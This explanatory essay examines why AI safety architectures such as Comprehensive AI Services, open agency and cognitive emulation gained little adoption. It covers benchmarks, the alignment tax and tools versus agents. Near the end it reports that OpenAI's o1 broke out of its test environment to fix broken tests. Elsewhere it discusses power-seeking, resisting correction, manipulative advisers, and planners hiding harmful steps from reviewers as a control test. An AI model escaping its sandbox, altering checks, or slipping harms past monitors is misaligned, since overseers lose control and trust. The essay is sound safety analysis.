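# AI safety architectures proposed without working prototypes or benchmarks

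## The proposals and the claim that they stalled for want of demonstrations

An architecture proposal in AI safety is a plan that specifies an AI system's parts, what each part does and how the system's builders train them. Between 2019 and 2023, a handful of researchers published such plans because they expected advanced AI built in the usual way to be dangerous. The main ones were Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS, unrelated to the Center for AI Safety, which has the same initials), two designs that share the name "open agency", and cognitive emulation. All of them were published as documents, not software. Meanwhile, the leading companies kept building large language models.

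One explanation is that the proposals stalled because nobody showed one working. By contrast, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training a model on people's comparisons of its outputs, also began as safety research, but its developers tried it on working models of increasing size, and it is now widely used. Judging this explanation is harder than it looks and requires some background on how language models work.

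### How developers make a language model

A language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a vast number of adjustable values called weights or parameters. In pretraining, developers feed it text and have it predict the next word. When it predicts wrongly, an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the right word more likely next time. The network develops whatever internal patterns help it predict, without anyone writing in rules of grammar or facts of chemistry. Pretraining a leading model takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

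The resulting base model is good at continuing text but is not much of an assistant, so developers train it further. In supervised fine-tuning, they give it examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs and the training process rewards the better ones. A program can often check the answer and assign the reward for mathematics or code, but it can't judge the quality of a letter of condolence, so RLHF uses human judgement for such tasks. When OpenAI (2022) announced its chatbot ChatGPT, it described using trainers' rankings of alternative replies to supply the reward.

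Scaling means making the model, the training data and the computation larger while leaving the recipe mostly alone. Its appeal rests on a regularity that Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured across a huge range of sizes. They tracked the loss, a number for how badly a model predicts text, and found that it falls along a smooth curve called a power law. For computation, a basic version is

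L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation, L∞ is a floor that the loss approaches, A is a constant and α sets how fast the rest shrinks. The exponent tends to be small. If α were 0.05, ten times the computation would remove only about 11 per cent of the loss above the floor, and a thousand times would remove about 29 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) accordingly describes scaling as large multiples of computation buying modest reductions in loss, and treats the law as a local pattern whose slope can change from one regime to another, not as a theorem.

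Modest but predictable gains are still valuable to someone planning a very expensive training run. Kaplan and colleagues also found that a network's width and depth hardly mattered over a wide range. This is "architecture" in the narrow sense, the layout of a single network. The safety proposals concern the layout of a whole system, including its parts and their roles, and the scaling results don't show whether layout matters at that level.

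Developers no longer scale only pretraining. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025, improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from computation at the time of use, when a "reasoning" model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

A model takes in text, images or sound and returns an output. To make it act, developers put it inside a scaffold, which is ordinary software that gives the model tools, memory, roles or other models to work with. An agent is a model set up in this way to pursue a goal over many steps with little supervision. A bare model asked to arrange a trip can write an itinerary. With a scaffold that includes a browser and a payment card, the same model, with identical weights, can look up the trains, find that one is full, change the plan and buy the tickets. Much of what makes a system more or less dangerous can therefore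 sit outside the model, in software that developers can rearrange without training anything new. Most of the safety proposals try to make use of this.

### The worry about a single opaque agent

The proposals respond to a fear, older than language models, of a single system that holds a goal, plans how to reach it and carries out the plan. *The Open Agency Model*, by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, divides the usual picture of such a system into goals, plans, actions and control. In this picture, the agent's goals are internal and by default include seeking power. Its plans are also internal and possibly unreadable to people, which makes them effectively secret. The agent performs the actions itself, perhaps against opposition. People trying to control it face a powerful and possibly deceptive adversary, and they may have had only one chance to set its goals.

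The standard argument for why an AI might seek power is that nearly any open-ended goal is easier to reach with more resources, and much harder to reach after somebody has switched the AI off or rewritten the goal. An agent that plans well enough will notice this, so it could gather resources and resist correction without hating anyone. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made this case at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and Drexler wrote parts of his work in response. People fear that this behavior would end in loss of control, meaning that AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it.

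Training by prediction and reward makes the problem worse in one respect, because programmers can't look up the plan as they could if they had written it. They have only the neural network's weights, which come without an explanation.

The people who wanted a different kind of system disagreed, though, about whether the main problem with an "opaque agent" was its opacity or its agency. Drexler thought it was mostly the agency. He accepted components that nobody could see inside, so long as each had a bounded job and the connections between them were open to inspection. His favourite example was a translator, which might draw on deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry and still only turn one text into another.

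The AI safety company Conjecture put much more weight on the opacity. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) uses the word "Magic" for computation that works without anyone knowing how, and complains that the field gets new abilities mainly by adding more of it. Conjecture found little comfort in scaling laws because they forecast loss, and developers can't predict from loss which abilities the next model will have or when a harmless system will become dangerous.

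### The proposals and the models of their day

Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) came first. Drexler presented it at a workshop in Puerto Rico on 3 January 2019, and the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research centre where he worked, published the book-length version, *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), that month. He argued that general ability could come from a growing collection of task-focused AI services, including one for developing new services, without an all-purpose agent at the centre. He had written the text between December 2016 and November 2018, before anyone had seen what a large language model would do. CAIS was only partly a recommendation, and his workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), are labelled "Mostly descriptive, partly prescriptive".

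On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2. The model had 1.5 billion parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, and was trained only to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reported that it wrote coherent passages of a page or more and set records on several tests without specific training for them. On the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, it scored 70.7 per cent, compared with a previous best of 63.7 and more than 92 for people.

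It was also erratic. It sometimes wrote about fires burning under water, and even on familiar subjects only about half of its samples were reasonable. It had some ability to translate, summarise and answer questions without special training, but specialised systems were still much better at these tasks. A reader of Drexler's report that winter could see separate AI systems doing separate jobs.

The next proposals came nearly four years later, after the competition had changed. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, free to anyone with an account. The chatbot could answer follow-up questions, admit mistakes and turn down some improper requests. OpenAI acknowledged that it produced plausible nonsense and might deny knowing something, then answer correctly when the user reworded the question. Sam Altman, the company's co-founder, called it an "early demo of what's possible", as quoted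 in The Decoder's *ChatGPT is a GPT-3 chatbot from OpenAI that you can test now*.

On 20 December 2022, David Dalrymple, writing as davidad, proposed the Open Agency Architecture (OAA) in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*. The OAA would separate learning about the world, planning and acting. It would use formal verification, a kind of mathematical proof, to check a system's policy against a model of the world that people understand. Dalrymple called the post an early draft, and in March 2024 he added a note that his later programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, had largely superseded it.

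Drexler's open agency model was in circulation by 23 February 2023. It divides a large task among AI systems that propose plans, criticise them, carry them out and monitor the results, while people make the important decisions. This time he considered language models from the start, and he allowed that large, highly capable models might fill any or all of the roles. The two open agency designs are easy to confuse, and the *Open Agency Architecture* page on LessWrong, the web forum where much of this discussion took place, credits OAA to both men. An organisation could attempt Drexler's model with existing tools, whereas OAA depends on a formal world model that somebody would first have to build.

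Conjecture proposed cognitive emulation, or CoEm, on 25 February 2023. It wanted to build systems that reason in human-like steps people can follow and that stay within roughly human limits. The company conceded that this was a slower path to general AI. It withheld the technical details because, it said, most other developers were racing to build the most powerful systems they could. Conjecture has since contrasted CoEm with what it calls the risky "default" path, in which a developer trains one superintelligent model as the core "brain", tunes it for generality and power, and then adds agents on top with open access to tools.

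A fair comparison has to account for when each proposal appeared. In early 2019, the competing system was a research model that needed several tries to produce a good paragraph. By the time OAA, the open agency model and CoEm appeared, a written proposal had to compete with a free product that anyone could test in a minute.

### The argument under test

Set out in full, the claim that the proposals stalled for want of demonstrations has four premises.

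1. The proposals had no comparable demonstration.
2. Developers of frontier AI did not adopt them.
3. Developers did adopt safety ideas that had a comparable demonstration.
4. The demonstration, and not something else, made the difference.

A comparable demonstration here means a test that measures the ability and safety of both a prototype and a standard model on the same tasks at the same cost. A prototype is a running system, however small, with the features central to the proposal. The tasks would normally come from a benchmark, a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule.

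The premises could fail in different ways, so each needs its own test. To establish whether the proposals lacked a demonstration, a search of the record must include small or partial prototypes and ones that other people built later. It must also define in advance what counts as a demonstration. Requiring a full-scale rival to ChatGPT would be too strict, since almost no research idea ever gets that far, but accepting any running code would leave the premise with very little meaning.

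Adoption is also hard to identify. A company can take up a design under its own name, borrow one part of it, or arrive at something similar for commercial reasons without having read the original. CAIS poses a further difficulty because it is mostly description, so it can come true without anybody adopting it.

The premise that successful safety ideas had working demonstrations rests largely on RLHF, which OpenAI credited at ChatGPT's launch with substantial reductions in harmful and untruthful outputs. One success is limited evidence. A proper test would also look for safety ideas that had good demonstrations but weren't adopted, and for ideas that were adopted without one.

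The argument depends most on its causal premise, which could be false even if the other three were true. RLHF might have spread because it made models more useful to customers as well as safer, or because developers could apply it to a model they already had instead of building a different kind of system. Causation could also run the other way. If people build prototypes of ideas that already look feasible and have funding, a missing demonstration would be a result of whatever else was holding a proposal back.

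## What would count as a demonstration comparable with a language model

Researchers use "demonstration" for anything from a careful argument to years of test results. To distinguish these, suppose somebody proposes that a second system, the reviewer, must approve each action an AI agent wants to take before the agent takes it.

Someone could argue for this design on paper by calculating that if the agent attempts something harmful on 4 per cent of tasks and the reviewer misses one such attempt in ten, only 0.4 per cent of tasks end in harm. The arithmetic is correct, but the one-in-ten miss rate is a guess. If both systems are copies of the same model, the reviewer may well share the blind spots that led the agent to attempt the harm.

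A toy example is a program running in a world so small that its author controls everything in it, such as a grid of 25 squares where the reviewer stops the agent from stepping on a marked one. It shows that the mechanism can work, but gives very little evidence that it is useful, because the author chose a world in which nothing could fool the reviewer.

A prototype of this design might be two language models, one handling a real mailbox and the other reviewing the first model's actions. Even if it were slow and did the job badly, its builders could learn something from it that they wouldn't learn from argument, for instance that the reviewer starts approving everything because the requests all look alike. A single chatbot told to "check your work" wouldn't qualify, since the proposal was to separate the two roles.

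A benchmark result is a score on tasks that other people can use to test other systems. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) stress in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score by itself describes performance on those tasks, and that any larger conclusion needs further assumptions. They write this as M ∧ A → I, where measurements M and assumptions A together support an inference I. Most disputes about demonstrations are about these assumptions.

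Repeating the test as the system grows provides evidence about scaling. *What is it to solve the alignment problem* lists, as a separate component of a safety goal, how confident one wants to be that the same techniques would work on more capable models. Tests at four sizes might show that the reviewer continues to catch requests it should reject, or that the agent gets better at wording those requests so that the reviewer approves them.

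A team can have some of these without the others. For example, it might have a proof but no program, or report a high score from a system that lacks the main feature it proposed.

Adoption also comes in degrees. At the lowest, people cite a design and argue about it. Next, somebody builds a prototype, then a company uses the design in a product, and finally developers use it to train frontier models, the most capable ones of their day. RLHF reached this last stage. The scale is a little unfair to architecture proposals, because its last stage suits training methods. An agent with a reviewer is an arrangement of models, and a company could run its whole business on it without changing how it trains any of them. For such a design, full adoption would mean use throughout a leading company's main products. A company can also adopt only part of the design, for example by copying the reviewer but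 dropping the rule that every action needs approval, and the part it drops may be the one that made the design safe.

### How scores came to settle arguments

In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, two leaders of early AI research, assigned a group of students to build a large part of a visual system over one summer. Freiesleben and Zezulka use this story to show how badly the field misjudged its problems. Researchers had promised their funders machine translation and object recognition within a few years, and they fell far short. Governments cut funding, and DARPA, the American military's research agency, had no clear way to tell whether anybody was making progress.

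The common task method dates from the late 1980s. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces it to Fred Jelinek at IBM and Charles Wayne at DARPA, who applied it to speech recognition and translation. An organiser publishes some of the data for a concrete problem and holds back the rest. Anyone may enter a system, and the organiser scores every entry on the held-back data by the same rule and publishes the ranking.

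This made methods easy to judge. A funder could see that a method made fewer errors than last year's without understanding it or trusting the people behind it, and an outsider with an odd idea could win. In *Data Science at the Singularity*, the Stanford statistician David Donoho (2023) argues that this approach became much more powerful once researchers also shared their data and code. The score gives everyone a reason to care about a result, and the shared code lets a rival rerun it the same day, change something and try to beat it. In his view, this loop explains recent progress in AI better than any particular technique.

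The best-known case is ImageNet, a photo-labelling contest that a neural network called AlexNet won in 2012. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher, recalled in *Perspectives on the State and Future of Deep Learning* (2023) that there had been "a lot of stigma around deep learning" and that minds started to change only after striking results on a benchmark people broadly understood. Donoho thinks other architectures, easier to explain and needing much less computation, could have delivered the same jump in performance, and that the industry might have invested its billions in one of them if somebody had entered it in 2012. His opinion can't be tested, but it's the best available support for the idea that a good design can fail for lack of a demonstration.

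The comparison with ImageNet applies imperfectly to safety architectures because they had no obvious contest to enter. ImageNet entries were scored on how accurately they labelled images, but no benchmark of similar standing measured how reliably people could correct a system that was going wrong.

### Scores for ability and scores for safety

Benchmarks also favour some methods over others. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) reports an argument by Koch and Peterson that several older approaches, including Bayesian networks and support vector machines, declined quickly after about 2014 partly because the standard tests suited deep learning, which reliably scored higher with more scale. A design that gives up some ability for safety is at a disadvantage on such tests.

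Many safety benchmarks turn out to be tests of general ability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined each chat model's scores on a dozen ability benchmarks into a single capability score, then checked how closely safety scores correlated with it. The correlation was 82 per cent for ETHICS, which tests recognition of everyday moral norms, and 81 per cent for TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions. The ability benchmarks correlated with one another at only 67.5 per cent on average. A company could therefore raise either safety score by training a bigger model and present the result as progress on safety.

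By contrast, more capable models did worse on tests of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat a user's own opinion back (−67 per cent), and on MACHIAVELLI, which scores harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventures (−50 per cent). These tests measure behaviour much closer to what worried the people who proposed new architectures. If bad behaviour grows with ability, a different design has room to show an advantage.

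Later work has complicated comparisons based on safety benchmarks. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests with the same safety label, such as refusal or bias, often ranked the models quite differently. Whether a language model did the grading predicted agreement between two benchmarks better than whether they shared a concept. They acknowledge that this may reflect the many dimensions of safety rather than bad test design. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a result that is harder to excuse. On R-Judge, a test of spotting unsafe behaviour by agents, always answering "unsafe" beat five of the systems tested. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) also found narrow coverage in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 170 tested only known,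 predefined risks and two looked for entirely unforeseen ones.

A test of a safety architecture has to measure the specific property the design is meant to provide, rather than general safety. For a design in which a reviewer checks an agent's actions, that is how often harmful actions get past the reviewer and take effect. For a system that is supposed to reason in steps people can follow, it might be how well someone who reads the steps can predict what the system does next. The test also has to measure ability, or a system that refuses every task would get the best score.

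### The alignment tax

Safety usually costs something, and people in the field call the cost an alignment tax. The most useful version is a ratio:

alignment tax = cost of the safer system ÷ cost of the standard system, at equal performance

A value of 1 means that safety is free, and a value below 1 means that the safer system is also the cheaper one. Jan Leike, who led alignment work at OpenAI, proposed nearly the same measure in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, though he counted only the extra computation and gave it as a percentage. If the safer model needs two attempts at every task to match the standard model's one, he calls that a 100 per cent tax, which is a ratio of 2. If it needs four attempts on a tenth of tasks and one on the rest, the ratio is 1.3. (Leike's post says 40 per cent for this case, but that figure includes the first attempt, which the standard model makes as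 well.)

Many papers define the tax as a drop in score instead. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026), for example, subtracts a model's score after safety training from its score before. This drop is easy to measure, but it doesn't account for any extra resources a system uses to keep its score up.

Neither version includes development taxes, such as researchers' time, or the delay before release, which Leike counts separately. For an architecture that needs a new kind of component, these could easily exceed the running costs by a wide margin. He thought that even a 10 per cent performance tax might be prohibitive in a competitive market, where customers can switch to a less careful supplier. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) similarly says that developers are more likely to implement a safety technique when it is simple to add and only slightly reduces a model's ability. EA Forum's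 *Alignment tax* credits the researcher Paul Christiano with distinguishing between lowering the tax and getting people to pay it. The second approach includes agreements among developers that nobody can undercut.

Because more computation improves performance, comparing systems that use different amounts of it can be very misleading. In *AI Agents That Matter*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) compared elaborate coding agents with much simpler methods. The elaborate agents, which debug their own programs, reflect on mistakes or explore alternative solutions, had all scored high on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. One of the simpler methods asked the model again, up to five times, whenever its program failed the example tests, adding a little more randomness each time. It did about as well as the best of the elaborate agents. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50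 per cent more than this method, and a third cost over 50 times as much.

As far as Kapoor and colleagues knew, none of the papers proposing the agents had compared them with simply retrying the same model, so readers had credited planning and reflection with gains that retrying could have produced. The elaborate methods may still help on harder problems. But an architecture deserves credit only if it outperforms the same model given the same budget and an obvious way to spend it, such as retrying.

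### A worked comparison

In a hypothetical example, a single model solves 60 per cent of a set of tasks at $1 per task and does something harmful on 4 per cent of tasks. A composed system, in which separate models plan, criticise and act, solves 55 per cent at $12 per task and does something harmful on 1 per cent.

The composed system's alignment tax looks small when measured as a drop in score, at 5 points. Measuring it as a cost ratio requires comparing the two systems at equal performance. The single model matches the composed system's 55 per cent if it skips one task in twelve, which lowers its average cost to about 92 cents per task. The composed system costs $12 per task, so the tax is about 13. Someone might still want to pay it. Over 100 tasks, the composed system costs an extra $1,100 and prevents three harmful actions, or about $367 each. That is a low price for preventing a wiped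 database, but far too high for preventing a rude email.

The single model could also have a budget of $12. Half would go to drafting up to six attempts at each task in a sandbox, a sealed-off copy of the working environment, and half to checking the drafts. Only a draft that passed the checks would take effect.

If a model solved 60 per cent of tasks on one attempt and six attempts were independent, at least one would succeed on more than 99 per cent of tasks. Real attempts aren't independent, because a model that fails a task once will often fail it again. For example, a model might always solve half of the tasks, never solve 30 per cent, and have an even chance on each attempt at the remaining 20 per cent. It would still solve 60 per cent on one attempt, but six attempts, with a checker that recognises a correct answer, would solve only almost 70 per cent.

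A checker that stops four in five harmful drafts would cut the rate of harm from 4 per cent to roughly 0.8 per cent, while one that stops only half would cut it to roughly 2 per cent.

| Invented system | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Tasks with a harmful action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model, one attempt | $1 | 60% | 4% |
| Composed system | $12 | 55% | 1% |
| Single model, six attempts, good checker | $12 | about 70% | about 0.8% |
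| Single model, six attempts, weak checker | $12 | about 70% | about 2% |

With the good checker, there is no longer a case for the composed system, but with the weak one the composed system is still safer and a buyer could reasonably choose either. The sandbox matters a great deal, because if all six attempts acted on the world directly, each with a 4 per cent chance of harm, about 22 per cent of tasks would include a harmful action.

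A defender of the composed system could fairly reply that a model with a separate checker is already a small composed system. I think that's right in substance, and it means the test is now about which arrangement of parts makes the best use of $12.

 Composition as such is no longer in dispute.

This comparison assumes that the difference in harm rates is real, but with few runs it may be due to chance. Suppose each system does 100 tasks, and the single model causes four harmful actions while the composed system causes one. If the two were equally dangerous, each of the five actions would be equally likely to come from either system, and a split at least as uneven as four to one would occur 37.5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the composed system is safer.

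With 500 tasks each and the same rates, the count is 20 against 5. If the underlying rates were equal, a split at least this uneven would occur only about four times in a thousand, so this is evidence of a difference. The size of the difference is still uncertain, somewhere between about 1 and 5 percentage points. Rare harms need far more runs. Ruling out a harm that occurs once in 10,000 tasks, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, takes about 30,000 runs without an incident.

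Published work often falls short of this. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks in which only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Expense limits even careful comparisons. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) kept the tools identical across architectures and did not change the models' weights, which is the right way to isolate the effect of the architecture, but it used only 20 to 100 tasks from each benchmark.

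For a comparable demonstration, testers need to give both systems the same tasks and budget, and give the standard model the obvious, easy improvements. They also need to measure the specific safety property claimed for the new design, over enough runs to distinguish a real difference from luck. Results at several system sizes make the demonstration stronger, but requiring them from the start would rule out nearly every first experiment.

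### Three hard cases

CAIS describes an industry, so there is no single machine to test. Its descriptive claims are forecasts about how AI will develop, which can be tested by comparing them with later events and did not need a prototype. But its claim that developers could get general ability from many bounded services, and would be safer doing so, could be tested on a small scale. The test could compare a handful of services, including one that builds new services, with one general model on a stream of unfamiliar tasks. The comparison would have to include the resources used to build each new service, since a general model can often take on a new task without one.

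Conjecture kept the details of cognitive emulation secret, but a system can be scored publicly even if its method is secret. Donoho describes contests, such as the million-dollar Netflix challenge to predict users' film choices, in which teams competed on shared data without generally sharing their code. Outsiders can't build on a secret method or find out why it works. For cognitive emulation, they also couldn't verify the main promise from a score, because that promise concerns how the system reasons, and an ordinary model could produce the same answers. A hidden system may therefore count as a prototype, but it can't count as a comparable demonstration until an independent examiner has looked inside, and it can hardly have persuaded developers who never saw it.

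The hardest proposals to test are those that aim to prevent failures only very capable systems could produce, such as deceiving their overseers for months. A weak prototype will pass any test for such a failure, but so will the weak standard model it is compared with, because neither is capable enough to produce the failure.

Testers could replace the composed system's planner with one trained to slip harmful steps into its plans, then count how many of those steps the other parts catch. This partial test would show whether the architecture can contain a bad planner of that strength. Repeating it with stronger planners and equally improved critics would show whether the planners or the critics gain an advantage as both improve.

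There is some precedent for trusting small tests. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says that researchers often tried out designs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, before scaling them up to ImageNet. The rankings of popular models on the two largely agreed, although the accuracy figures didn't carry over. But both tested the same kind of skill on the same kind of problem. A planner that can model its critics may behave in ways that no weaker planner could, in which case applying the small test's results to the large system would again depend on argument.

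RLHF hasn't been shown to work on superintelligence either. Leike wrote that at some point more capable models "can't be aligned with the same techniques", because people would struggle to evaluate the work they were supposed to be rating. But RLHF's developers could show that it improved the models they had. A fair standard requires the same kind of demonstration from the architecture proposals and doesn't require proof about superintelligence from only one side.

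## Comprehensive AI Services and the rise of general models

Drexler's 2019 report on Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) challenged the assumption that general intelligence must exist in a single machine. He defined a service as a task performed for a client, which may be a person or another program. A service delivers a bounded result, using bounded resources, in a bounded time. For example, a translation system takes in a sentence, returns a translated sentence, and stops.

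The bounds matter because the usual argument that an AI would seek power assumes an open-ended goal. Drexler recalled Marvin Minsky remarking, in about 1990, that even the goal of playing the best possible game of chess could justify turning every available resource into chess-playing machinery. But a system that has to pick a good move within a minute on fixed hardware gains little by spending that time looking for more hardware. Drexler concluded that optimising such a system harder would tie it more closely to its task. This depends on the task being well bounded. As an example of a task that isn't, he described a system with internet access, rewarded for money flowing into an account, that might bet against a company and then crash a power grid.

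Each service in Drexler's proposal is bounded, so the generality comes from the service of developing new services. He argued that advances in AI will let people automate all human tasks bit by bit, including the parts of AI research that people still do. AI research breaks down into jobs such as designing training algorithms, building benchmarks and laying out chips, and none of them needs a system that can do everything. AI could therefore improve very quickly without any single system rewriting itself.

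Drexler also separated learning from acting. An expert who took a drug that blocked new long-term memories would still be an expert, and each released version of a piece of software can likewise stay fixed while people use it. The developers collect experience from all the copies, so a fleet of N self-driving cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would take. They then train a new version centrally and test it before release. This helps safety because users get the same system that the testers examined.

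### How a request for a drug would travel through the services

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares gave the example of a superintelligent system that is told to cure cancer and then steals resources and kidnaps people for experiments. Drexler replied in one chapter that biomedical research consists of many different jobs, and that nobody sensible would give all of them to one agent. Together with his chapter on engineering design, this reply suggests that a request for a new antibiotic would be handled roughly as follows.

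1. A conversational service asks the client what the drug must do and which side effects would rule it out. A model of human approval, trained on what people have written about good and bad outcomes, adds requirements the client forgot.
2. A second service turns the answers into a technical specification, such as which bacterial protein the molecule should block.
3. A generator proposes molecules, simulators test them and a scoring service ranks them. This repeats until some candidates meet the specification.
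4. If no existing service can predict, say, whether a molecule will get through the bacterium's outer membrane, a development service trains one that can.
5. Independent critics look for dangers in the leading candidates.
6. People compare the costs, benefits and risks of a shortlist and decide what goes to trial. The trial results help developers improve the next version of each service.

For the fourth step, something has to notice that a service is missing. Drexler suggested representing every task and every service as a vector, a long list of numbers, and training these representations so that a service lies close to the tasks it does well. A common measure of closeness is

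similarity = (t · s) / (|t| |s|)

where t is the task's vector and s is the service's. The value is 1 when they point the same way and near 0 when they are unrelated. A request with no close match falls into a gap, and the system passes it to a development service. The search itself was already practical. Drexler cited an algorithm that found the 100 nearest neighbours among more than ten million vectors in milliseconds, and Alibaba was using it to recommend products. It was less clear that closeness would predict how well a service did an unfamiliar task, and he listed questions of this kind for experimenters to explore.

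The shortlist in the last step creates a different problem, because an adviser can get results by manipulating the client. Suppose plan A is worth 10 if the client follows it, with a 50 per cent chance of acceptance, and plan B is worth 8, with a 90 per cent chance. A system that maximises expected results ranks B higher, at 7.2 against 5, and can raise its score further by learning to persuade. Drexler's solution was to score each plan only on its value if accepted. Plan A then ranks higher, at 10 against 8, and persuasion does not raise the system's score. He conceded that the market might undo this, since vendors whose advice is most appealing may sell more of it.

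Splitting up the work also lets a monitor see which services a project uses. Drexler's example was a food-production system that starts requesting help with neurotoxins. Drug design is harder to monitor because it ordinarily requires knowledge of poisons.

### A forecast and a recommendation

Drexler acknowledged that CAIS was both a prediction of where AI was going and a proposal for how to build it. He thought this overlap was fortunate because developers more readily adopt safety measures that fit what they are already doing.

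CAIS is also hard to test, partly because some of Drexler's central sentences combine a forecast with a recommendation. He wrote that different kinds of service "will or readily could be" built as substantially distinct systems. If developers build one general system instead, the forecast is wrong, but the claim that they readily could have built distinct systems stands until somebody tries and fails. Drexler also gave no dates for most of his forecasts.

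Small prototypes already existed for parts of the descriptive half. Drexler cited programs from 2016 and 2017 that used reinforcement learning to design neural networks, within limits set by people. For the prescriptive half, a team could have combined a few dozen existing networks with a task-matching system and an automated service for training new networks, then given the combined system tasks that none of its parts had seen. Google already sold a product that automated some of the training. Drexler described these pieces in detail but did not report a system that joined them.

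### Drexler's own score in 2023

In 2023, after GPT-4 appeared, Drexler reviewed his report almost section by section. His largest correction concerned specialisation. He had envisioned specialised systems providing specialised services, but he found one general technology that could translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions.

In 2019, Drexler found it difficult to imagine what it could mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. He also argued that an all-purpose agent would be needlessly complex, because its builders would have to put every function into one system. In 2023, he wrote that language models undercut this argument "significantly (but not decisively)".

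The table lists his main expectations beside his own comments. The last column updates the score to late 2026 and is a judgement, since few of the forecasts had a precise threshold.

| Expectation in 2019 | Drexler's comment in 2023 | Score by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI automates AI research piece by piece, without a self-modifying agent | Consistent so far; language models help to train language models | Right so far, though general models do much of the work |
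| Learning and acting can be separate | Reinforced; models learn a great deal without acting | Right about pretraining, less so about later training on tasks |
| Different services come from different systems | One technology serves many roles, with adaptation for each | Mostly wrong |
| Putting broad abilities in one system adds needless complexity | Significantly but not decisively undercut | Mostly wrong |
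| AI can learn to predict human approval | This has happened | Right, though prediction doesn't guarantee good behaviour |
| All-purpose agents offer no compelling value | Still a world of services, but such agents now seem likely | Wrong about demand |
| People can oversee very fast AI research without slowing it | The situation has not arisen | Open |

Drexler was assessing his own work, and "consistent with this picture" is a weak test when rival pictures would fit the same facts. He also skipped the chapters on design, biomedical research and strategic decisions, which contain much of the detail about how CAIS would operate. Still, he gave himself lower marks on the points that mattered most.

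He still thought the abstract model fit reality quite well. Developers adapt general models to particular jobs by fine-tuning and prompting them, so a translation app and a coding assistant can offer separate, bounded services even if they share the same weights. This is a fair description of the products of 2023.

The rise of general models weakens the safety argument for Comprehensive AI Services more than it weakens the description of AI. In 2019 Drexler expected abilities far from a system's task to be "reliably absent", so that a translation system, for example, could not steer a vehicle. He never required systems to have narrow knowledge, but this kind of inability was a useful extra safeguard. A general model working as a translator may also be able to write malware. Its training, instructions and permissions keep it to its job, but all of these can fail or be changed. Drexler acknowledged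 in 2023 that language models could readily act out the worst kinds of agent.

Developers have since moved much further towards agents. They connected GPT-3 to a command line within weeks of getting access to it in 2020, and the leading companies now train general models to carry out long tasks with tools. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that users want agents, which gives companies a commercial reason to build them. It also recounts how OpenAI's o1 model, while working on a bounded task, broke out of its test environment to fix broken tests so that it could finish.

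### Whether agents outcompete tools

The objection that users would want agents predates CAIS. Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which was online by August 2017, argued that an AI that only gives advice will lose to one that acts, for reasons of both economics and intelligence.

The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law. If a human step takes up a fraction h of a process and everything else becomes instantaneous, the process speeds up by at most 1/h. A trading system in which a person accounts for half the delay can at most double its speed, so its owner has a strong reason to remove the person. People can also start to make the results worse. Gwern describes chess contests between teams of humans and computers, in which the human partner helped at first, but by around 2007 human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong move, increasingly decided games.

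The argument from intelligence is that a system learns better when it can choose what to learn from. Suppose researchers want to find the dose at which a compound becomes toxic, to within 1 per cent of the possible range. With randomly chosen doses they need on the order of 100 tests, but if each test splits the remaining range in half, they need seven. Gwern cites a toy problem with the same pattern, where reaching an error rate of ε takes around 1/ε random examples but only around log(1/ε) if the learner chooses them. He adds that an agent can choose only to answer questions, so the best agent can't be worse than the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help.

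Much of this is compatible with CAIS. A service that picks the next dose to test is acting, but its task still ends when it finds the threshold, and Drexler explicitly included task-focused agents among his services. The disagreement is about broad goals held for a long time. Drexler expected people to hand over fast, tactical decisions and keep the strategic ones, where quality matters more than speed. In his view, a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options. Drug development supports him to some extent, because a week of human deliberation hardly delays a clinical trial that takes years, but high-frequency trading supports Gwern, because human deliberation is too slow for it.

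Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, doubted that the strategic exception would last. If a chief executive can't improve on an AI's advice or on another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep the executive. Its separate services then merge into one system, perhaps with the goal of maximising shareholder value. According to Ngo, Drexler agreed that this was dangerous and thought it more relevant than other threats. Even if a person could check an AI's advice as quickly as a driver checks a suggested route, the AI would be doing the executive's job, and the person would be more like a board member who can stop it.

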